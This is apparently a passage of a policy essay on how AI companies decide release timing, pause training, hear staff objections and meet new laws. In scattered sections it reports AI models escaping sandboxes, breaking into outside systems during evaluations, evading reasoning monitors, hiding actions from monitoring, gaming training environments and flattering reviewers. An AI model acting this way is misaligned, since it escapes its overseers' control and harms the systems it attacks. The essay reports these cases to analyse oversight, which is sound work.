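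Even this limit may be too low, because the trials are rarely independent. Testers might write 100 scenarios and reword each one 100 times. If the model's behaviour hardly depends on the wording, they have run something closer to 100 trials than 10,000, and the limit rises to about 3%.

In real use, one failure can also make others more likely. An attacker who finds a wording that gets past a filter will use it again and share it. Agents can pass discoveries to one another, as OpenAI's agents had a chance to do when they exchanged messages before the Hugging Face attack.

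A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises the test, more trials of the same kind reveal little about how it will behave with customers. After Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, the company wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a deliberately faulty exercise that the model can't solve within the rules, to see whether the model breaks them. Running a test like that for a day can teach the company more than running the old ones for another month.

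### When another week is worth it

The value of waiting can be worked out with invented numbers. A company has finished its planned tests, and its reviewers think there is a 5% chance that the model has a serious flaw they haven't found. If the flaw exists, another week of testing would have a 60% chance of finding it, and engineers could then repair it. Releasing the model with the flaw would cause $500 million of harm. Each week of delay costs $10 million.

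The week is worth the chance that the flaw exists, times the chance of finding it, times the harm avoided:

0.05 × 0.60 × $500 million = $15 million

This is more than the $10 million cost, so the company should wait.

If the week of testing finds nothing, either the testers missed a real flaw (a probability of 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%) or there was no flaw (95%). The chance that the model has the flaw is now 0.02 / 0.97, or about 2.1%. A second week with the same 60% chance of finding it would prevent about $6.2 million of expected harm, which is less than the delay would cost. The company should therefore release the model, even though doing so still carries about $10 million of expected harm.

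| Week of testing | Chance of a flaw at the start | Value if the harm is $500 million | Value if the harm is $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | $15 million | $150 million |
| 2 | 2.1% | $6.2 million | $62 million |
| 3 | 0.8% | $2.5 million | $25 million |
| 4 | 0.3% | $1.0 million | $10.1 million |
| 5 | 0.1% | $0.4 million | $4.0 million |

If the flaw would do ten times as much harm, the company should test for four weeks instead of one. It doesn't need to test for ten times as long, because each week of testing that doesn't find the flaw makes it less likely that the flaw exists.

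The answer changes if the company bears only part of the harm, say 30% through lawsuits and lost customers, and the public bears the rest. The first week of delay is then worth only $4.5 million to the company but still costs it $10 million, so it skips even that week, without anyone having misjudged the risk. In this example, the company would have to bear at least two-thirds of the harm for waiting to be in its own interest. This is a practical reason for the rule that OpenAI's safety committee may not consider shareholders' financial interests, since a director who follows the rule should count the whole $500 million.

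At a real company, both the 5% chance of a flaw and the 60% chance of finding it would be guesses, but reviewers can do the most to change the second. If the testers only repeat last week's tests, their chance of finding the flaw might be just 5%, and the extra week would be worth $1.25 million. So a reviewer who asks for another week should say which tests will be run.

### Shorter test periods in 2024 and 2025

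Press reports suggest that OpenAI's test periods became much shorter after GPT-4. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company now gave testers days instead of months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that GPT-4 had six months of testing, while some newer models had less than a week. The word "reckless" came from someone testing the models at the time.

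The number of days spent on testing is a rough measure of how thorough it was. OpenAI had to invent many of its tests for GPT-4, and later teams could rerun them automatically in an afternoon. But some studies, such as those that compare how novices perform a laboratory task with and without the model's help, take weeks however well a company prepares. A few days may be enough to repeat old tests on a slightly better model but far too little time to look for a new kind of danger.

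OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, the company's leaders had set the launch date, and staff squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Post. OpenAI had sent staff invitations to a launch party before the tests began.

A member of OpenAI's Preparedness team disagreed in part. He said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but he also called the timing "squeezed" and said the team had resolved not to do it that way again. To prepare, the team had rehearsed and had human testers standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with the company's leaders in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already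 checked.

The fallback was probably the best part of the plan, because OpenAI could still have launched on time after a bad result, with some loss of quality. The preparation was less help to the Safety Advisory Group, which had to judge the results. The team warned the group in advance that it would have little time to analyse them, and this gave it less chance to notice a missing test or ask for a new one. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners and would allow more time in future.

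### Astra's four weeks

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was willing to slow down publicly. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement.

After more testing in those weeks, OpenAI stopped saying that it could not rule out the Critical level and said that Astra had reached it. Astra had a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known software flaws, but staff worried that it might have seen the answers in training. They made a new test from 20 serious and more recently discovered flaws in a browser component. Astra did well on that too, and while doing so it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then set it against a hardened browser, and it worked out how to take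 over the computer of anyone who opened a particular file.

The company also reported stronger safeguards. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, staff gave the models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and left nearby systems open as bait. Sol tried to access them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but by the rule of three, even 200 tests without an attempt would be compatible with a true attempt rate of 1.5%.

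OpenAI attributed Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which began with the data for its earliest training, so the delay can explain at most part of the improvement. OpenAI had apparently not published an earlier release date either, so the 27 days from warning to release may include weeks that it would have needed anyway. After the delay, Astra could still sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI released the model with that weakness and disclosed it.

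### What the training pauses found

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training and testing of unreleased models. Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped the research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then reviewed each one to decide which could resume. For a further period it moved work into better isolated environments, starting with safety and alignment research. That order was sensible because those teams were the most likely to find out what had gone wrong. OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

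OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August. About three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. It had kept a few internet connections after July for purposes such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of those services, Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October with no internet access.

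Those 11 days are the clearest case of a company using a delay well, because the agents found specific faults and OpenAI removed the connections those faults depended on. One fault was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use, so outsiders benefited too. But OpenAI had already spent weeks that summer hardening its systems, and had judged them ready for its largest run while most of these weaknesses were presumably still there. It might have found them in August if it had attacked those services as hard then.

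OpenAI's own assurance that the repairs are complete is also not quite enough. METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, found further weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

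In April 2026, before its models had caused a public incident, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. Environments are sets of tasks in which a model earns rewards for success, and Anthropic trains its models partly in them. A faulty environment can reward cheating, for example by giving full marks for changing a test instead of fixing the program. When the freeze began, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It rebuilt its review process and required staff to recertify every environment they had fixed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after repairs.

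A later Anthropic experiment gives some idea of what such faults can do. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other companies' systems to get a better score. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as bad. Because the researchers had concentrated the faults, the experiment doesn't measure how much harm the freeze prevented. But it does make spending a month on tedious repairs seem reasonable.

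In February, Anthropic had accepted a much smaller delay to fix a fault early in training. It noticed that a model was learning to flatter an imaginary reviewer in its notes, so it returned to an earlier version of the model, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments. Catching such a fault the week before launch may set a company back months.

None of this prevented the incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations run by outside partners. The spring's security work had focused on Anthropic's own systems and, by the company's account, had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity evaluations, briefly paused its own, and stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks. It used the time to build a detector that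 blocks escape attempts before the model's command runs. Some environments were still off at the end of August because nobody had yet reviewed them by hand.

Human reviewers had also undone part of the earlier work by sometimes dismissing automated monitors' warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, which left those environments in training. Anthropic responded by making flags harder to dismiss, which was less disruptive than another freeze and probably more useful.

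### Drug deadlines

AI companies have only a few years of experience with pauses, and they chose what to publish about it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a much longer record. Since the 1990s, it has promised to decide on most new drugs by a deadline. At the time of the main study, the deadline was ten months after the application, or six for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

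Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, showed that approvals bunched up in the weeks just before a deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the maker for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at any other time. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US label.

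Those estimates are very imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. Difficult drugs may also take longest to review, so they would reach the deadline more often and would cause more problems however they were reviewed. But the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, and many of those were presumably difficult too.

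FDA staff replied in a letter to the journal that the data contained errors and that the association was no longer statistically significant after they corrected them. The researchers reran their analysis on corrected data and stood by their conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, as well as signs that deadlines cut into the last stage of deliberation. The effect is probably real, but it would be unwise to rely on the original estimate of its size.

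Even if it is real, the deadlines may have done more good than harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), estimated that faster access to drugs saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn took away at most about 56,000. The danger seems to lie in the last few weeks, when a reviewer with an unanswered question has to choose between approving the drug and missing the date. An AI company with a fixed launch date puts its testers in the same position.

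### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch. The forecast was unusually cold, and they feared that the rubber seals in the boosters' joints would be too stiff to hold back the hot gas. They wanted the seals to be no colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break, talked among themselves for about half an hour, and then recommended launching.

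Some of the missing knowledge was available that night. The discussion of temperature focused on flights with damaged seals, and damage had occurred on both cold and warm days. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at every flight and found seal damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. An engineer could have charted this within an hour if someone had thought to include the flights without damage.

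Waiting a day or two for warmer weather would also have helped, even if nobody had used the time to think. But the seals would still have been badly designed. NASA had known of damage to them since 1981 and had kept flying while engineers worked on the problem. Over those four years, managers grew more used to the damage, since each shuttle that came home safely seemed to show that the seals were good enough. But 24 flights without a disaster were weak evidence that the seals were safe, because by the rule of three the true disaster rate could still have been as high as about one in eight.

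Thiokol's engineers later said they had felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. More hours would have helped them little under that standard, because they had no way to prove that the seals would fail.

### Fast decisions that went well

Kathleen Eisenhardt found a different pattern in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), a study of how top managers at eight microcomputer companies made important decisions, such as whether to launch a new product. The fast teams used more information than the slow ones and compared more options at the same time. They continually tracked current figures on their business and consulted one or two experienced colleagues early. When they disagreed, they tried to reach a consensus, but let the responsible executive decide if they couldn't. The faster companies also performed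 better.

The study covered only eight companies, and good companies may find it easier to decide quickly. It measured commercial success, and a computer maker that misjudges a product mostly hurts itself. Even the fast decisions took weeks or months, so the study can't be used to defend a contract negotiated in two days.

Still, it explains how a company can decide faster without making a worse decision, by doing most of the preparation in advance. An AI company could keep its tests ready to run, draft contract clauses for each red line and have its lawyers look for weaknesses in them, and know which engineer to ask about a classified network. It would then need few days to consider a contract, much as OpenAI's rehearsals in 2024 let it run a large set of tests in a week.

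### What delay costs

In the worked example, a week's delay cost $10 million, but the harm a delay does also depends on who is waiting for the model. Hospitals and software companies could use a model like Astra to find flaws in their own systems before criminals do. If its release is delayed by a month, those flaws stay open a month longer, and no one will trace a break-in during that month back to the delay. People tend to blame a company for harm from a product it released and rarely for harm from one it held back, so reviewers may give too little weight to the harm from waiting.

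Rivals can reduce the benefit of waiting as well as raise its cost. Suppose half of the $500 million of harm would happen anyway, because customers would switch to a competitor's model with the same flaw. The first week of testing then prevents only $7.5 million of expected harm and is no longer worth its $10 million cost. This calculation is easy to abuse, because it holds only if the rival's model has a similar flaw, and an executive who wants to launch has an incentive to assume it does.

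OpenAI's recent delays do not seem to have ruined the company. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about two to seven weeks after the original release was due. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic had also paused some of its training that summer, which probably made the delays less harmful competitively for both companies. Slowing down would be a harder choice for a company whose closest rival was speeding up.

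Customers also set deadlines, as the Pentagon did when it gave Anthropic until 5:01 pm on a Friday. A supplier can ask what the customer will lose by waiting until Monday. If the customer needs a public commitment by the end of the week but no working system for months, the supplier can sign with a written condition that the system will not go live until the safeguards are finished.

A model held back from release still carries the risks of internal use, so if staff keep using it during a six-month delay, the company needs safeguards for those six months.

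### Waiting periods and conditions

A company could require a fixed wait, say 14 days between the final draft of a sensitive contract and its announcement. Compliance is easy to check, and a junior lawyer with doubts doesn't have to persuade anyone that she needs the time. But 14 days would be too long for renewing a translation service and too short for a new kind of surveillance work. Busy people would also tend to leave the draft unread until just before the wait ends.

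The alternative is for the company to announce the deal only when it has met certain conditions. Anthropic did something similar in the spring, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. The return date depended on the work, so a team could go back as soon as it finished, but not before.

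The value of a pause depends on how precise the conditions for ending it are. In September, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Beaumont. That condition rests on executives' confidence, which outsiders can't check. A stricter one would require that agents fail to reach the internet during a week of determined attempts, and that someone outside the team confirm the repairs.

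For a contract like OpenAI's with the Pentagon, the company might require the following before any announcement:

- Every red line has a clause, and a lawyer who took no part in the talks has looked for lawful ways around it.
- The company has listed which technical safeguards exist and which are still plans, and it can refuse to go live without the planned ones.
- A named person with the authority to block the deal has read both results and signed.

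A competent lawyer could do the first of these in a few days, about as long as OpenAI took after its announcement to close the gap on purchased data. If she found no problems, the company could go ahead that week, but a 14-day rule would make it wait.

The people who want a launch may relax its conditions at the last moment, a weakness that fixed waiting periods share only in part. Thiokol's engineers had a clear condition, 53°F, and their managers dropped it in half an hour. So the people who negotiated a deal should not be able to waive its conditions, and any waiver should be in writing with reasons. A short fixed wait also helps, because two working days between the last signature and the announcement give an engineer time to speak up if she thinks her colleagues approved something without enough scrutiny.

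## How employees' objections reach the decision

Employees often see a weakness in a deployment before executives or directors do, but their warning can change the decision only if someone with authority hears it before the company commits. On the evening of Thursday 26 February 2026, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that there would be more talks about the Pentagon the next day "with our safety teams before we decide what to do", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. He also promised an all-staff meeting as soon as possible. He spoke to staff on Friday afternoon and announced the agreement that night, so an engineer who first heard the terms at that meeting had a few hours to find a problem and persuade someone to act.

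### From a word with a manager to resignation

| Route | Who hears the objection | When it usually arrives | Cost to the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The employee's own team, and perhaps the reviewers | During testing or drafting, while changes are cheap | Usually little, unless the manager badly wants the launch |
| Formal or anonymous report | A compliance team or a designated officer | Days or weeks after the employee notices the fault | Some risk of exposure and retaliation |
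| Direct access to the board | One or more directors | Before launch, if the employee can reach them in time | Anger from the executives she bypassed |
| Open letter | Executives, the press and the public | Often after news of the plan is out | Her name is attached to it, which may hurt her career |
| Disclosure to a regulator | A state or federal authority | Often after internal routes have failed | Possible retaliation, and doubt about whether the law protects her |
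| Resignation | Colleagues, and the public if she explains herself | Often after the decision | Her salary, unvested shares and any say in the next decision |

Some testers said before the launch that the GPT-4o update felt slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway. So raising an objection early isn't enough to stop a launch if the people who hear it can set it aside.

Few employees can go straight to a director. OpenAI said in 2024 that it held regular question-and-answer sessions with its board, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. These sessions suit general questions better than confidential doubts about a colleague's test results. Murati's complaints about Altman reached the other directors in 2023 through Sutskever, who was both her colleague and a director.

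People take a resignation seriously because the employee has given something up. But she can no longer see what the company does next, and her objection may come too late, as Kalinowski's did. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about existential risk, and the news spread widely online. Amodei then published his essay calling on the industry to slow down (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This sequence doesn't show that the resignation prompted the essay, and Anthropic also had incidents of its own to respond to.

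### The channels at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct, which includes intentional breaches of the company's AI safety policies, from safety concerns. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. Staff can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026).

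OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns, such as weak safeguards or a gap in the launch process, in ordinary discussions. Staff can also take a concern to the Compliance team at any time. Compliance asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for this review and doesn't treat it as a formal investigation.

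This procedure could help an employee whose evidence never reached the decision-makers, but it offers less to one who thinks they misjudged evidence they had seen. If OpenAI's negotiators had read the surveillance clause and thought it strong enough, Compliance could have closed a colleague's objection because the right people had considered it. Even the faster misconduct procedure would have been too slow for the Pentagon deal, since OpenAI could have waited until the following Monday to acknowledge a report made that Thursday evening and still met its target.

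Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's earlier policy because employees' reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Compliance now runs the process, but OpenAI doesn't say in the policy whether Compliance answers to the legal team.

Anthropic has a separate channel for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, reports that outside evaluators also seem able to use it, and that an external service handles anonymous reports. By default they go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but an employee who distrusts the officer can go to the board instead. Employees may need that option because, under the 2025 version of the policy, the officer and the chief executive made the final decision on a model together. The channel doesn't cover other kinds of misconduct,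 so an employee couldn't use it to object to a bad contract that complied with the policy.

Neither company appears to publish how many reports it receives or how many changed a decision. AIWI claims to have evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' policies. It also cites research by Kohn and others, who found that the employee had reported internally in more than nine out of ten federal whistleblower cases about retaliation by a company. AIWI suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, but the figure can't establish this, because most employees probably try their own company first.

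### The "Right to Warn" letter

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), his refusal put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover concerns about risk, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators. They also asked for a culture of open criticism and no retaliation against people who go public, according to Whistleblower Network News. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous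 hotline and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

A month later, ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff for taking concerns to federal regulators and required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI denied that its policy had ever barred such reports.

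OpenAI's written policy on raising concerns, which it published in October 2024, now meets several of these demands. Under the 2026 version, staff may report to a government authority without notifying the company, and an anonymous safety concern can reach the board's committee. Other companies were slower. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic answered that it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private. It has since published the one that covers concerns about its scaling policy.

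The request about going public remains largely unmet. OpenAI still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets and lists leaks to the media as misconduct. It notes in its policy that EU law protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as imminent danger, but makes no similar promise to employees in the United States.

### Whether the law would protect an objection to a rushed contract

California's SB 53 protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. When nobody has broken the law, only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected for reporting a catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this definition could cover a large share of a company's staff or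 only part of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Contractors, whom companies often hire to test models, have no protection.

An employee who sues has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. *California § 1107.1* (Counsel Stack, 2025) also allows a court to block the retaliation while the case continues and to award her legal fees. These remedies are a more serious threat to a company than the state's fine of at most $10,000.

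The burden of proof matters because motives are hard to establish. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 would make a company in this position prove its case only if the employee had reported a breach of the law or a catastrophic risk, and a product's effect on children may be neither.

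SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and show reports and responses to directors at least once a quarter. A warning about a two-day negotiation could therefore reach the directors almost three months late without the company breaking the law.

Signing a contract in haste would not by itself count as a catastrophic risk. Under the definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, the risk must meet the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Mass surveillance fits none of these categories. An autonomous weapon might fit the second, but the law excludes the federal government's lawful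 activity. An employee would have better protection if the company had broken its published framework to meet a deadline. But the main companies' frameworks don't appear to require anyone to approve a contract, so rushing to sign one may not violate them.

No federal law appears to have closed this gap by the start of December 2026. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, would cover contractors as well as current and former employees. They could report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. A tester could report that a system misidentifies targets without foreseeing 50 casualties. A complaint that a decision was rushed would not be enough unless it also described a danger.

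Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons also proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were still circulating other proposed additions to that bill in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and it is unclear whether the whistleblower amendment will survive.

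### What companies did after staff protests

The clearest case of employees changing a company's course came in 2018, when Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew it, and days later published AI principles that ruled out weapons. But Google let the existing contract run into 2019, kept other military work and removed the list of banned applications from its principles in 2025.

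Later protests at Google achieved less. In spring 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with Israel. In May about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. When Time reported the letter that August, signatories said they had received no meaningful response.

In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI published "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter asking their leaders to refuse the Pentagon permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Engadget counted more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at nearly a thousand. It is unclear whether the letter affected Google's talks with the Pentagon.

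OpenAI signed its agreement the day after the letter began to circulate. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at the company, then wrote in a public post that he didn't think "this deal was worth it", and the post drew nearly 500,000 views, Nolan reported. Within days, OpenAI changed the surveillance terms but not the weapons clause. Customers, lawyers and reporters were also pressing for the change, so nobody can say how much of it was due to the staff.

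More than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but they didn't ask any company to slow down at the time. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

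The letter is weak evidence that staff can change their employer's mind, because executives also signed it. The signatories argued that competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer. Fortune (2026) linked the pauses partly to growing concern among researchers, but both companies were also dealing with models that had broken into outside systems.

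In 2018, Google employees asked the company to give up one military contract, which was small by Google's standards. That was much easier to grant than a request to end all military work. The contract was also coming up for renewal, which gave them a date to aim for.

### Staff as unelected decision-makers

Pentagon officials have already objected to a private company dictating how the government uses AI, and the company's engineers, whom nobody elected, have even less claim to decide this than its board. Many employees are also poorly informed about the contract they oppose. They may know it only from the news, and secrecy rules can prevent executives from correcting a mistake. If a few hundred people who are hard to replace threaten to leave, they could stop lawful work that voters support.

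Staff pressure doesn't always favour caution. The letter that OpenAI's employees signed in November 2023 helped reverse Altman's dismissal, which was the strongest act of oversight the company's board had attempted.

These arguments are persuasive against giving staff a veto, but much less so against listening to them. A tester who reports that a filter misses one harmful request in five is making a claim that colleagues can check, whether or not anyone elected her. An engineer who thinks her company should never work for an army is expressing a moral view. Executives should hear it, partly because she may resign, but her technical knowledge gives it no special authority. Many employees' objections contain both a factual claim and a moral view, so whoever receives one should have the factual claim tested before the company signs.

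### Independent lawyers for disputed contracts

In March 2026, some OpenAI staff and outside analysts proposed that independent lawyers read the full Pentagon contract and share their analysis with concerned employees. This would have helped employees who had only partial information. The lawyers could have answered a narrow question, such as whether the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models to track Americans through purchased data, without revealing the rest of the text.

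This would be hard to arrange. The lawyer would need a security clearance to read any classified terms, and probably the Pentagon's consent. If OpenAI circulated a memo on the weaknesses of a signed contract, it might lose the legal privilege that keeps such advice out of court, and a leak would give government lawyers a list of loopholes to use. Lawyers might also disagree, as Mulligan and Bullock did about whether the contract locked in current policy on weapons, and they could not tell from the contract whether a filter works.

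Most of these difficulties are smaller before the company signs, when it can still close a loophole that the lawyer finds. Staff would then need to know only which questions she asked and whether the final text satisfied her. They should have some say in those questions, because a company that chooses both the lawyer and the questions can get reassurance without addressing the real problem. Employees may also have to take part of a review on trust, as they did when OpenAI published only a short summary of WilmerHale's investigation of Altman's dismissal.

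A company could reserve this review for contracts that touch one of its red lines or that one of its own reviewers has objected to in writing. The executive would still decide whether to sign. If she signed despite a gap the lawyer had found, the board's safety committee should receive the lawyer's finding and the executive's reasons before the company announced the deal.

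## What laws, accords and outside assessors require of internal decisions

Since 2025, laws in the EU and several US states have begun to cover how AI companies decide whether to release a model. In September 2026, six companies also made similar promises at the White House. Most of these rules concern who is responsible for severe risks, how a company assesses them and whether outsiders can check its work. None of them would have required OpenAI to review its Pentagon agreement before announcing it.

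### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies with the most advanced models can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, but those that don't sign it must still obey the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta declined.

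Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which has the full text of that part, covers the decision itself in more detail than California's law does. A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the "systemic" risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models) acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

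Before a release, the company also writes a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what could make that judgement wrong, how the company decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. Executives may take more care over a decision they will have to describe to a regulator. But the company doesn't need the AI Office's approval. It normally submits the report by the day of release, and it may send the full version up to 15 business days late if it first provides a shorter one. If the AI Office disagrees with the decision, people will often already be using the model.

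Commitment 8 of the code requires signatories to divide up responsibility for these risks and gives a model arrangement:

| Responsibility | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages the risks | A board committee or another independent body |
| Managing the risks | The executives who run research and product development, and the managers below them |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | At least one executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
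| Assuring the board that the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

A company that adopts this arrangement counts as complying, but it may choose another. Like the Three Lines Model, which it resembles, the arrangement leaves open who can stop a launch, because none of its four roles comes with that power. OpenAI's safety committee could fill the first role even if it lacked the approval right that California's attorney general obtained for it.

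The code's resource requirement may be more demanding for OpenAI. People with these responsibilities must have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's safety committee has no known staff of its own, and the AI Office could ask whether that is appropriate.

The code contains little about deliberation time. It requires a company to have its safety framework in place at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, but sets no minimum period for studying the test results.

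### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a safety framework. The final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires the framework to cover how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the internal governance that ensures staff carry out these steps.

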